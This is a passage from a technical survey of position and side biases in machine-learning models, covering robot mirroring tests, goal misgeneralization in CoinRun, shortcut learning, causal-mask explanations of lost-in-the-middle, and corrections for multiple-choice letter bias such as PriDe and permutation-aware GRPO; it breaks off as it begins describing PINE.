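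Two other approaches have done better when the scene changes. *SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an equivariant action component to a pretrained model, and success on rotated scenes rose from 41.5% to 90.4% in one group of LIBERO tasks. Singh and Kanjilal also discuss ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE almost always succeeds under LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes. However, it receives depth measurements and object outlines, so it isn't exactly comparable to models that use only ordinary images.

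None of these position tests measures a preference for left or right. An evaluator could measure this by moving the target equally far to either side of the robot's midline and comparing the results.

### The coin at the end of the level

A game-playing agent can also learn to reach a place instead of the intended goal. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to run and jump past obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

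During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward, so the score could not distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

Moving only the coin was a better test here than mirroring the whole level. In a mirrored level, the agent would have to run left, which it had never practiced. If it failed, the evaluator could not tell whether it had the wrong goal or lacked the skill. With only the coin moved, the level required the same running and jumping as before, and the agents reached the end, which showed that they had the skill.

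### Asymmetries with physical causes

A robot may behave differently on its two sides because one motor is more worn or the load sits off-center. Equal commands then produce unequal movements, and a good policy should compensate. Abreu and colleagues designed a training method that adjusts its estimate of which left and right actions correspond while the policy learns. On a simulated four-legged robot with deliberate imbalances, the method matched or outperformed others in most cases.

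An evaluator can estimate how much of a robot's asymmetry comes from its policy and how much from its body by reflecting each observation before it reaches the policy and each action the policy outputs. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of left turns and 60% of right turns without reflection. With reflection, the two scores will swap if only the policy is lopsided and stay the same if only the body is. If the robot instead succeeds on 70% of left turns and 80% of right turns, both contribute. The left side's advantage has changed from 30 points to −10, so the body accounts for about 10 points of the original gap and the policy for about 20, assuming the two effects add. The test works best for policies trained in simulation. A policy trained on the real robot may have learned to compensate for a weak motor, and reflecting it would apply that compensation to the wrong side.

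Flipping a camera image of a robot does not always produce what the camera would record in the mirrored scene. In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on one side of a table and tested them on the other. The real arm's wrist always sticks out to the right, but in the flipped training images it sticks out to the left. When the task was to fit a square part, a standard policy trained with mirrored data succeeded on 86% of attempts on the original side and 46% on the mirrored side. Laying random images over the training pictures, to make the policy less sensitive to irrelevant details, raised success on the mirrored side to 79%. Starting from a network that already recognized objects raised it to 93%. On a task with a coffee machine, no version exceeded 35% on the mirrored side.

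An equivariant policy trained without mirrored data fell from a 92% success rate on the square-part task to 0% when the task was mirrored. Differences between the flipped and the real images are a more likely cause than the random noise that the policy adds as it computes each movement, which is Zhuang and colleagues' explanation. That noise is equally likely to push left or right, so it should leave the average success rate the same on both sides.

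Traffic rules can also make asymmetric behavior correct. Where cars keep to the right, a left turn usually crosses oncoming traffic and a right turn does not, so a self-driving car should be more cautious when turning left. Mirroring the road is a valid test only if the evaluator also reverses the rule, the road signs and the position of the other cars. Even then, a failure may only mean that the car has never driven in a country that keeps to the left.

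## Finding the cause and deciding whether it is a shortcut

Two models can favor option A equally strongly for different reasons. One may have learned from exams in which A was usually correct, while the other may pick A only when two options seem equally good. The cause affects which fix will work and whether the next model is likely to have the same fault.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
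|---|---|---|
| A lean in the training data | Retrain with the lean removed or reversed | The asymmetry shrinks or reverses too |
| The architecture | Measure the network before training | The asymmetry is already there, whatever the random starting weights |
| A chance lean that training amplified | Train several times with different random seeds | The favored side varies from run to run |
| Indecision between near-equal answers | Compare easy and hard items, and feed empty inputs | The asymmetry vanishes on easy items |

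Several causes can be at work in one model. The first three tests require access to the architecture or the training process, so an outside evaluator can often run only the last.

### A lean in the training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to classify pictures as stars or moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between object and location, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the locations instead of the shapes.

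At least three rules fit the training pictures: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test that keeps the same arrangement can't show which rule a network has learned. The architecture also matters, because this network had separate weights for every part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues say a convolutional network could not have taken the same shortcut, but that is slightly too strong, since padding gives convolutional networks some information about location.

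Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, deliberately gave question-answering models a lopsided training set. They used SQuAD, in which a model has to mark the words in a passage that answer a question. Of its 87,599 training questions, they kept the 28,263 whose answers were in the first sentence. The table compares three models trained on these questions with the same models trained on a random sample of equal size. The scores are F1, which measures how well the marked words overlap with the correct ones:

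| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 70.5% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Answers only in the first sentence | 27.9% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| The same questions, with each passage's sentences shuffled | 65.2% | 81.9% | 86.2% |

Shuffling the sentences recovered most of the lost performance without changing the questions or answers, so position was the main cause. The second version of BERT scored 85.8% on test questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1% on the others. A test set with the same skew in answer position as the training set would not have revealed this fault.

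A milder skew in the training data did no visible harm. In the full training set, 32% of the answers are in the first sentence, far more than in any other. BERT trained on that set scored 88.7% on first-sentence answers and 88.6% on the rest. Finding a skew in the data therefore doesn't show that it biased the model.

Yu, Han and Park ran the retraining test on eight dense retrievers in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (2026). A dense retriever turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how similar their lists are to the question's. Dense retrievers are among the search models that Zeng and colleagues found to do worse when the relevant text comes late. Yu, Han and Park trained each model on four sets of about 41,000 questions, with the relevant text always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the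 end, or equally often in each position.

All eight models came to favor the position they had trained on. When the relevant text was near the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the relevant text was far into the passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Before this training, models that read in both directions had leaned slightly toward the beginning and left-to-right models toward the end, so the training data could override an existing tendency.

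Yu and colleagues measure how much position matters as one minus the ratio of the worst position's score to the best position's. For Qwen3-0.6B, this was 0.409 in the most lopsided version and 0.068 after balanced training. Across the models and tests, balanced training reduced it by 56–87%. It never reached zero, so there may be other causes.

These results show that data can set the direction of the bias. They don't prove that existing retrievers came to prefer early text that way. Proving it would require balancing the data those retrievers learned from. The explanation is plausible because news articles put the main facts first, and relevant passages come early in the documents of MS MARCO, a common training set. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) describes an easier way to balance existing data, by shuffling the parts of each long caption before training an image–text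 model.

### The causal mask

In most language models, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If *h*ₜ is the model's internal state at token *t*, then:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Suppose a prompt gives the question, then the options, then a passage containing the answer. The model computes the states at the options without information from the passage, so they are the same whatever the passage says. The passage's tokens can use information from the options, but any comparison of the two has to rely on those fixed option states.

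*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured the effect of the passage's position on four reading exams, using 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is about what they scored with no passage at all.

Ok and Lee tested two other explanations. One was that the models forget the options by the end of the passage, but they recalled 94.7% of the options with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. The other was that the models are unfamiliar with seeing the passage last. Five examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, and models with and without instruction training had similar gaps between the two orders. Both results are weak evidence against a data explanation, because five examples can't replace retraining and both versions of a model learn from the same pretraining text.

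The comparison between architectures is more informative:

| Model | What each token can draw on | Advantage of putting the passage first |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Earlier tokens | 14.7 points |
| FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention | Earlier tokens | 18.5 points |
| Flan-T5 | The whole prompt | 2.3 points |
| Dream, a diffusion model | Tokens on both sides | Near zero |
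| BERT and similar models | The whole prompt | 0.02 points |

BERT's result means little if the model was mostly guessing, because guessing produces no gap whatever the architecture. Ok and Lee set aside some small Mamba models for that reason. Flan-T5 and Dream are better comparisons, although they also differ from the other models in their training.

The researchers then changed the flow of information inside the 21 models. With the passage first, they stopped information in the passage from reaching the options, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. This was 12 points lower than with the passage last, so the blocking must have done other damage too. The opposite change avoids this problem. With the passage last, they replaced the options' internal states with those from the passage-first prompt, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2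 points, which is over half the gap between the two orders.

Reasoning step by step also halved the gap, as expected if it gives the model more chances to compare the options with the passage. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap fell from 11.8 to 2.0 points. The mask evidently accounts for much of the effect, but no single change removed all of it.

The loss also varied with the correct letter, from 22.4 points when the answer was A to 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee attribute this to D being closest to the passage. The same pattern would appear if the models tended to choose D when they couldn't use the passage. A rotation set would help separate the two explanations.

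### Three accounts of the U-shaped curve

The mask may also help to explain why many models use the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle. Take a prompt of three tokens, in which each token gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The table shows how much each one contributes to the final state of the third token:

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
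| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In the second layer, the third token draws on the second, which already contains information from the first. The first token therefore contributes both directly and through the tokens after it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of masked attention, this effect grows with depth until the output depends only on the first token, although real models don't behave that way.

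One reason is that real models have residual connections, which carry a token's existing state forward and add the new information to it. The last row shows the result if the two are mixed equally. The third token then keeps much of its own content, and the second contributes least.

#### Present before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out this calculation for any number of layers. Let *x* be a token's place in a long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With *H* layers of masked attention and no residual connections, its influence on the final token is:

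(ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H* − 1)!

With two layers, this gives 2.3 at one tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.7 at the midpoint and 0.1 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the final token.

Chowdhury found this lopsided U-shape in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks. Removing Qwen2's position code made almost no difference. Qwen2's valley was deeper after training, and the ratio of highest to lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

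Influence here means how much a small change to a token alters the model's final state, not how accurately the model retrieves a fact. In the untrained network, the advantage at the end is also limited to a single token. It spreads over the last 10–15% of the prompt only with training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why a model uses the whole last document well.

#### Learned from the demands of the task

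In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

Models trained on the first task recalled nearly every word, usually starting from the beginning of the list. Models trained on the second favored the end. Training the GPT-2 models on both tasks made their accuracy on the whole list U-shaped. The larger Llama model remained almost perfect but began its answers at either end of the list.

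The architecture still mattered. On the whole-list task, an older kind of network that processes words one at a time also favored the beginning, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, had no preference. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that models favor the beginning only when both the task covers the whole list and the model processes it from left to right.

#### A balance of forces

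Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer as a mix of a token's old state and what it draws from other tokens:

*R* = (1 − *λ*)*I* + *λA*

*A* holds the attention weights, adjusted in some models to account for later steps of the calculation, and *I* leaves every token unchanged. The mask shifts influence toward the beginning. A smaller *λ*, which means stronger residual connections, and position codes that favor nearby tokens both shift it toward the end. The resulting pattern of influence is often U-shaped, but not always.

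The researchers estimated *λ* separately for each layer of trained models. Across 30 combinations of model and text, their predictions were much closer to the measured influence than those of Wu and colleagues, with an average distance of 0.09 compared with 0.62. Chowdhury objects that numbers taken from trained models can't show what the architecture does before training. This limits how well the theory can explain where the influence comes from, but the theory can still describe a trained model correctly.

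#### What would decide between them

| Account | Where the U-shape comes from | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury, March 2026 | The mask and residual connections | Influence is U-shaped before training, and ordinary training leaves it so |
| Salvatore and colleagues, October 2025 | A mix of demands for recent and distant information, shaped by the architecture | Accuracy changes shape when the training tasks change |
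| Herasimchyk and colleagues, February 2026 | The balance of the mask, residual connections and position codes | The shape of influence follows the balance and need not be a U |

The accounts are only partly comparable, because two predict influence and the other predicts accuracy. To compare them, researchers could train one architecture from scratch on each kind of task and measure both quantities throughout training. If accuracy becomes even across positions while influence stays U-shaped, the built-in shape does not limit retrieval. If accuracy dips where influence does on every task, the architectural accounts gain support.

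In the word-list experiment, GPT-2 recalled words almost perfectly from every position when the task required it, even though the model has both a mask and residual connections. The architecture therefore doesn't force a dip in accuracy, at least in lists of 64 words, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that it does.

Results from other models are also evidence that trained models need not have a U-shape. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models on questions about images and retrieved documents, and in five of six cases found an advantage for early documents with no recovery at the end. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) usually found better recall near the question than at the opening, but reports a case where recall was better at the opening.

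Explanations for the advantage at the end also differ. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) attributes it to a positional bias toward nearby tokens, whereas Chowdhury attributes it to residual connections. Both could be right, each about a different stage of training. When the weights are random, Qwen2's position encoding has no consistent effect on which tokens get more attention, but training can give it one.

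To compare a network before and after training, an evaluator needs a measure that can detect a dip in the middle both times. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) subtracts the average influence in the middle from the smaller of the averages at the two ends. The result is positive only if both ends exceed the middle, so a strong preference for one end isn't counted as a U-shape.

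Scrambling the text is a less conclusive test. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* shuffled the words and found that the importance of each position hardly changed (*r* > 0.99). This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the text in the prompt. It could still come from the training data, since scrambling the prompt doesn't change what the model has already learned.

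### A chance lean that training amplified

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples. If chance decided which side a model favors, training it again with another seed will sometimes reverse the preference. The two-legged stance described earlier fits this pattern, since the same training put a robot's right foot in front twice and its left foot once.

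The evaluator should record the size and direction of each lean, for example as +10 points for left and −10 for right. Leans caused by chance can be large, but their signs vary, so they average out near zero over many runs. A lean caused by the data or the architecture has the same sign each time. Three runs are too few to tell the two apart, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, while six do so only once in 32.

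Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with three seeds on two of their eight models, and the effects of the training data remained stable. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the bias in those two models.

Developers rarely train a large language model more than once, so comparing models of different sizes from one family is a rough substitute for comparing repeated training runs. Zheng and colleagues found no common favorite letter within such families, which could be due to chance or to the differences in size. Saved copies from different points in training can also show whether a strong preference grew from a slight one.

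An untrained network with a single set of random weights will usually favor one side a little, so the evaluator should average over many random seeds before attributing the preference to the architecture.

### Indecision between near-equal answers

In the Bradley–Terry model with an order term, the log-odds of choosing X over Y are *d* + *b* when X comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second, where *d* is the difference in strength and *b* is the advantage of coming first.

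If *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, the model chooses X 67% of the time when X is first and 43% when it is second, so its preferred option changes. If *d* is 3, the figures are 97% and 92%, so the model prefers X in either position. The position bias is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the preferred option only when *d* lies between −*b* and *b*.

Any modest bias, whether it came from data, architecture or chance, would produce an effect that vanishes on easy items. The bias changes an answer when the model is undecided, but only the other tests can explain why the model favors that particular position.

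The evidence from exams is consistent with this. Flips tend to occur on near-ties, and Ok and colleagues found that this held even among questions the model got wrong in every order, so the pattern doesn't just reflect accuracy. They then estimated each model's letter preference from 5% of the questions. On the rest, the answers that changed leaned strongly toward the letters the model preferred. It is still unknown whether the model's uncertainty causes the flips.

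Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, deliberately varied the uncertainty. They gave five models 7,609 Italian questions with two possible answers each, and tested each question with the answers in both orders. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. They then removed the passage, and finally replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. Position bias was almost absent in the first version and strong in the last. Three levels of difficulty without a numerical scale can't establish that the bias grew exponentially, which is how Labruna and colleagues describe it.

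Their last version is close to an empty-input test. To run one on a multiple-choice exam, the evaluator keeps the instructions and letters but gives every option the same meaningless text, then records which letter the model chooses over many calls. For images, the evaluator can use a blank gray picture, as in the test of the model that defaulted to "left".

An empty input shows what the model does without evidence, which may differ from what it does with weak evidence. Ok and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrections based on such inputs sometimes made results worse. The evaluator should therefore check that the model favors the same letter on empty inputs as on real questions where its answer flips.

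### Shortcut, useful regularity or tie-break

Before calling an asymmetry a shortcut, the evaluator should show that position predicted the answer in training and that the model follows position even when clear evidence points elsewhere. The version of BERT trained on examples with answers in the first sentence meets both conditions. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin also meets them, since it could still avoid the obstacles.

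Using position can be correct. Suppose 80% of the answers in a collection of news articles are in the opening sentence. Before the model processes the question, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of that sentence. If the text supports a later sentence equally well, choosing the opening sentence is right 80% of the time. If the text favors the later sentence by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for the later sentence, and a model that still chooses the opening one gives position too much weight.

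Yu and colleagues' retrievers show that such a preference can pay off. The table gives the average ranking scores of all eight models on three standard tests:

| Test | Trained on beginnings | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.393 |

In FEVER and HotpotQA, most of the relevant text is near the beginning of a document. In SciFact it is more spread out, and the advantage of favoring beginnings disappears. A company whose documents resemble those in FEVER might reasonably prefer a retriever that favors beginnings. Ko and colleagues argue against learning such patterns, because nobody can guarantee that answers will appear in the same places in real use. Even where the pattern holds on average, the preference makes retrieval worse when the relevant text is elsewhere. After training on beginnings, ModernBERT-large scored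 0.778 when the relevant text came at the start of a long passage and 0.447 when it came at the end.

The regularity also has to exist where people use the model. When an evaluator shuffles exam options, position carries no information, so no preference for a letter can help. The same is true when a company lists two job applicants in random order.

A tie-break is the mildest case. If two answers are equally good, choosing the first is as accurate as choosing at random. But a model can also be undecided between a right answer and a wrong one, and then the flip reveals a gap in its knowledge. Real ties can also matter if they all go the same way, because one applicant or supplier then gains every time.

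### A decision procedure

1. Confirm that the asymmetry exceeds the changes that occur when the same input is repeated, and that the transformation is valid.
2. Divide the items by difficulty, using other models' results or, if available, the gap between the top two options. If only near-ties flip, treat the asymmetry as a tie-break, and check whether the ties all favor one position.
3. Feed empty inputs to find the model's fallback answer. If it matches the favored position on real items, a standing preference probably decides the close cases.
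4. Check whether position predicts the right answer in the training data and in actual use. If it does in both, test items where strong evidence contradicts the usual position. A model that follows the evidence is making sensible use of a regularity.
5. If the model follows position against clear evidence, break the link between position and answer while keeping the task equally difficult. If accuracy then collapses and position predicted the answer in training, call the asymmetry a shortcut.
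6. If retraining is possible, balance the data first, then compare at least six seeds, and measure untrained networks with many sets of starting weights. If it isn't possible, report the behavior and leave its origin open.

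## Correcting the score or the model, and reporting what remains

A company uses a model to send each customer's message to one of four departments. The departments are always listed in the same order, and the model picks the first one too often. An evaluator can get a fairer score by asking every test question with the list in each of its four rotations and averaging the results. But the company's model still sends too many messages to the first department, because averaging corrects only the score.

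The company could run the four rotations on every real message and take the most common answer, which would cost four times as much. It could also retrain the model so that one call is enough. A corrected score describes what users will get only if the company applies the same correction when it deploys the model.

Telling the model to be fair takes less computation, but it did not work for GPT-3.5-turbo. When Zheng and colleagues told the model that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its bias on MMLU, measured by RStd, rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

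### PriDe: dividing out the letter preference

PriDe assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to its preference for that letter times its belief in the option beside it:

*P*(letter *i*) ∝ preference(*i*) × belief(option at *i*)

The method then has four steps:

1. Run a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%, in every rotation.
2. For each sampled question, multiply a letter's probabilities over the *K* rotations and take the *K*th root. Every option stands beside every letter once, so the beliefs add the same factor to each letter, and only the preference can make the results differ.
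3. Rescale the results to add up to 1, then average them over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the estimated preference, and choose the largest.

None of this requires the correct answers. In the example below, the model believes in mercury, iron, copper and tin in the proportions 4:2:1:1, and it favors A over each other letter by 3 to 1:

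| Options A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mercury, iron, copper, tin | 75% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| tin, mercury, iron, copper | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| copper, tin, mercury, iron | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| iron, copper, tin, mercury | 50% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Fourth root of the product | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The last row recovers the 3-to-1 preference for A, which becomes 50% for A and 16.7% for each other letter after rescaling. If the model then assigns 45% to A, 30% to B, 15% to C and 10% to D on a new question, dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 0.9, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.6, so the answer changes from A to B.

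With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 1.15 calls per question on average. Zheng and colleagues found the estimate stable for samples of 2% to 20%. It also carried over from one subject area to another, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different. They therefore advise estimating it again when the questions change.

PriDe needs the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt instead, which raised the number of calls per question from 1.15 to 115. The method also applies one average preference to every question, so it will correct too much or too little where the model's preference varies by question.

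### The reversal product

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed asking each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiplying each option's two probabilities, and choosing the option with the largest product. On six exams, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average of the two orders.

In the last rotation above, the model wrongly chose iron. The reverse of that order puts mercury at A and iron at D:

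| Option | Iron first | Mercury first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 33.3% | 75% | 0.250 |
| Iron | 50% | 12.5% | 0.063 |
| Copper | 8.3% | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| Tin | 8.3% | 6.3% | 0.005 |

Mercury now wins, but the preference for A still affects the scores, because mercury and iron were each listed as A once, while copper and tin never were. If copper had been the model's first choice by a small margin, it could have lost.

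Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so an option receives the preferences for both letters in its pair. Writing each preference as an amount added to the logarithm of a letter's probability shows which ones cancel:

| Preference | A, B, C, D before | A, B, C, D after averaging each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Declines steadily from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Alternates | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
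| Favors the two ends | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| Favors A alone | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

With two options, any fixed letter preference cancels, because both options receive both letters.

Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to models' scores on MMLU questions. Steady and alternating preferences didn't change any of the reversal product's answers, but the product didn't remove a preference for the first and last options. PriDe largely removed every kind of preference they tried. In the models' own preferences on four-option exams, about half of the unevenness remains after the pairing, on average.

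### What the two corrections leave behind

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on exams with at least three options. They also tried a simpler relative of PriDe that divides by each letter's average probability. "Stable but wrong" means that a model chose the same wrong option in every rotation:

| Correction | Placement range | Model pairs that trade places | Change in accuracy | Change in questions stable but wrong |
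|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Average letter probability | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |
| Average letter probability, then reversal product | 4.6 points | 10.5% | +2.9 points | +6.8 points |

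PriDe and the reversal product both lower RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, but the reversal product reduces flipping far more, which an evaluator who looked only at RStd would miss. Under the reversal product, 15.9% of the questions stopped flipping and 0.9% started, compared with 3.5% and 2.7% under PriDe. PriDe mostly changes which letters the flipping answers fall on.

This also explains why PriDe doesn't make rankings more stable. If an exam spreads its correct answers over the letters, a general preference for A makes a model get some questions right and others wrong in every rotation, so removing the preference has little effect on the total score. Models with similar scores swap ranks because individual answers change, and about as many answers still change after PriDe is applied.

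The reversal product settled 39% of the newly stable questions on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option most often across the orders. A question that the model used to get right in one rotation out of four now counts as wrong in all four. That is reasonable for measuring what the model knows, but it means a deployed system no longer gets such a question right even occasionally. The gains on other questions are larger, so average accuracy still rises.

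These results come from open-weight models that mostly chose a letter without reasoning first. Both corrections are probably less useful for a model that writes out its reasoning, since by the end of that reasoning one letter usually has nearly all the probability.

#### Accuracy and stability can move separately

Hanna and Feng tested other ways of asking the question. In one, the model reasons before choosing. In another, which they call two-stage prompting, it answers in its own words without seeing the options, and a second call matches that answer to an option. The table gives changes on MMLU, in points, compared with choosing directly:

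| Model | Method | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reason first | +7.3 | −7.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Two-stage | −0.3 | −7.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reason first | +1.0 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-stage | −5.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason first | +6.5 | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-stage | +0.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 |

Two-stage prompting made GPT-4.1 mini more stable but not more accurate. For Llama, it lowered the flip rate and raised RStd. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the larger ones show that none of the three scores predicts the others.

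A method can have a flip rate of zero and still be less accurate. When Hanna and Feng replaced the second call with a program that compares texts, the order of the options could no longer affect the result, but accuracy fell sharply. Having the model score each option separately also removes the order, though on MMLU the tie-breaking rule then determined whether the answer was right on 21.2% of questions for Llama and 4.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For nearly every model and exam, the most accurate method was to have the model reason before answering in every rotation of the options, then take the most common answer.

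#### Placing the correct answers where the model is least likely to guess

Another way to correct a score is to reorder the answer options for each model. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) uses prompts without content to estimate which positions a model favors, then puts correct answers more often in the positions it chooses less often. Position can affect scores a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when all the correct answers were in its least favored positions.

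The method can overcorrect. Suppose a model guesses A half the time and each other letter 16.7% of the time. If the evaluator places correct answers in inverse proportion to those rates, A is correct 10% of the time and each other letter 30%. The model's guesses are right 20% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that guesses evenly. A rotation set gives both models 25%, and it doesn't depend on whether a model shows the same preference on prompts without content as on real questions.

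### Training on permuted options

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* changes the model itself. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Ordinary GRPO treats each order of the options as a separate prompt. If a model used as a judge is always right in one order and always wrong in the other, every answer's reward equals its group's average, and the model learns nothing from either group.

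The permutation-aware version puts the answers from all the orders into one group, so the right answers in the first order score above the average and the wrong ones in the second score below it. For exams, the group covers the four rotations and the reverse of the original order. Each answer also gains or loses a point for agreement with the group's most common choice:

| Answer | For being right | For agreement | Total |
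|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the most common choice | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right, but not the most common | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the most common | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and not the most common | −1 | −1 | −2 |

When the model usually picks the same wrong option, a correct answer therefore gets no more reward than the usual mistake. The researchers also tried doubling the weight on agreement, which would give the mistake more reward than the correct answer. Training could then teach the model to choose the wrong option consistently on such questions, much as the reversal product does. On average, this risk did not outweigh the benefits. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-8B's most common choice over all 24 orders was right 30.4% of the time before training, 43.8% after ordinary GRPO and 56.7% after the permutation-aware version.

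The next table gives the share of answer pairs on which a judge reached the same verdict in both orders:

| Model and test | Before training | PriDe | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 25.2% | 46.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 34.8% | 16.2% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 56.3% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 45.5% | 48.8% | 62.6% | 70.0% |
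| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 83.4% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1% | 63.5% | 74.2% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary GRPO, and grouping the orders adds another 1.0 to 7.4 points. Even the largest model still gives contradictory answers on a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs.

Training may also have made the models consistent mainly under the kind of swap it used, which changed both an answer's position and its letter. On PreferenceBench, another set of answer pairs, the trained Llama gave matching verdicts on 87.2% of pairs under that kind of swap, but on only 62.8% when just the letters changed and 66.9% when just the positions did. An evaluator should therefore test a repaired model with changes that its training did not include.

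### Flipped images in training

The usual fix for image models is to add a flipped copy of each training image with the same label. This works for "a cup on a table", but the label "a cup to the left of a plate" becomes false when the image is flipped, so training on the copy teaches the model that "left" can mean either side.

One solution is to avoid flipping an image when left and right matter. *Augment the Pairs* (2023) skips the flip if the caption contains "left", "right" or a compound such as "leftmost".

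Swapping the words instead is harder than it seems, because "the last cake left on the tray" would become "the last cake right on the tray". But skipping the flip removes examples that could help a model learn to tell left from right. *SVQA-R1* (2025) keeps them by pairing each flipped image with the changed answer, so the model has to switch from "left" to "right". It also changes the coordinates of objects, so in an image 640 pixels wide, a box from pixel 100 to pixel 250 moves to pixels 390 to 540.

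Flipping images can harm a model even when no words are involved. Some training methods require a network to give an image and its reflection similar internal features. *Heterogeneous Contrastive Learning* (2020) added a part to the network that records where things are, and found that, with this part in place, flipping lowered later scores for finding and outlining objects by 0.4 points each. The loss is small, but developers normally add flipping to improve results.

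### Attention that ignores the order of documents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, describe PINE, which makes a model's output independent of the order of its documents without retraining. It changes two parts of the calculation in every layer:

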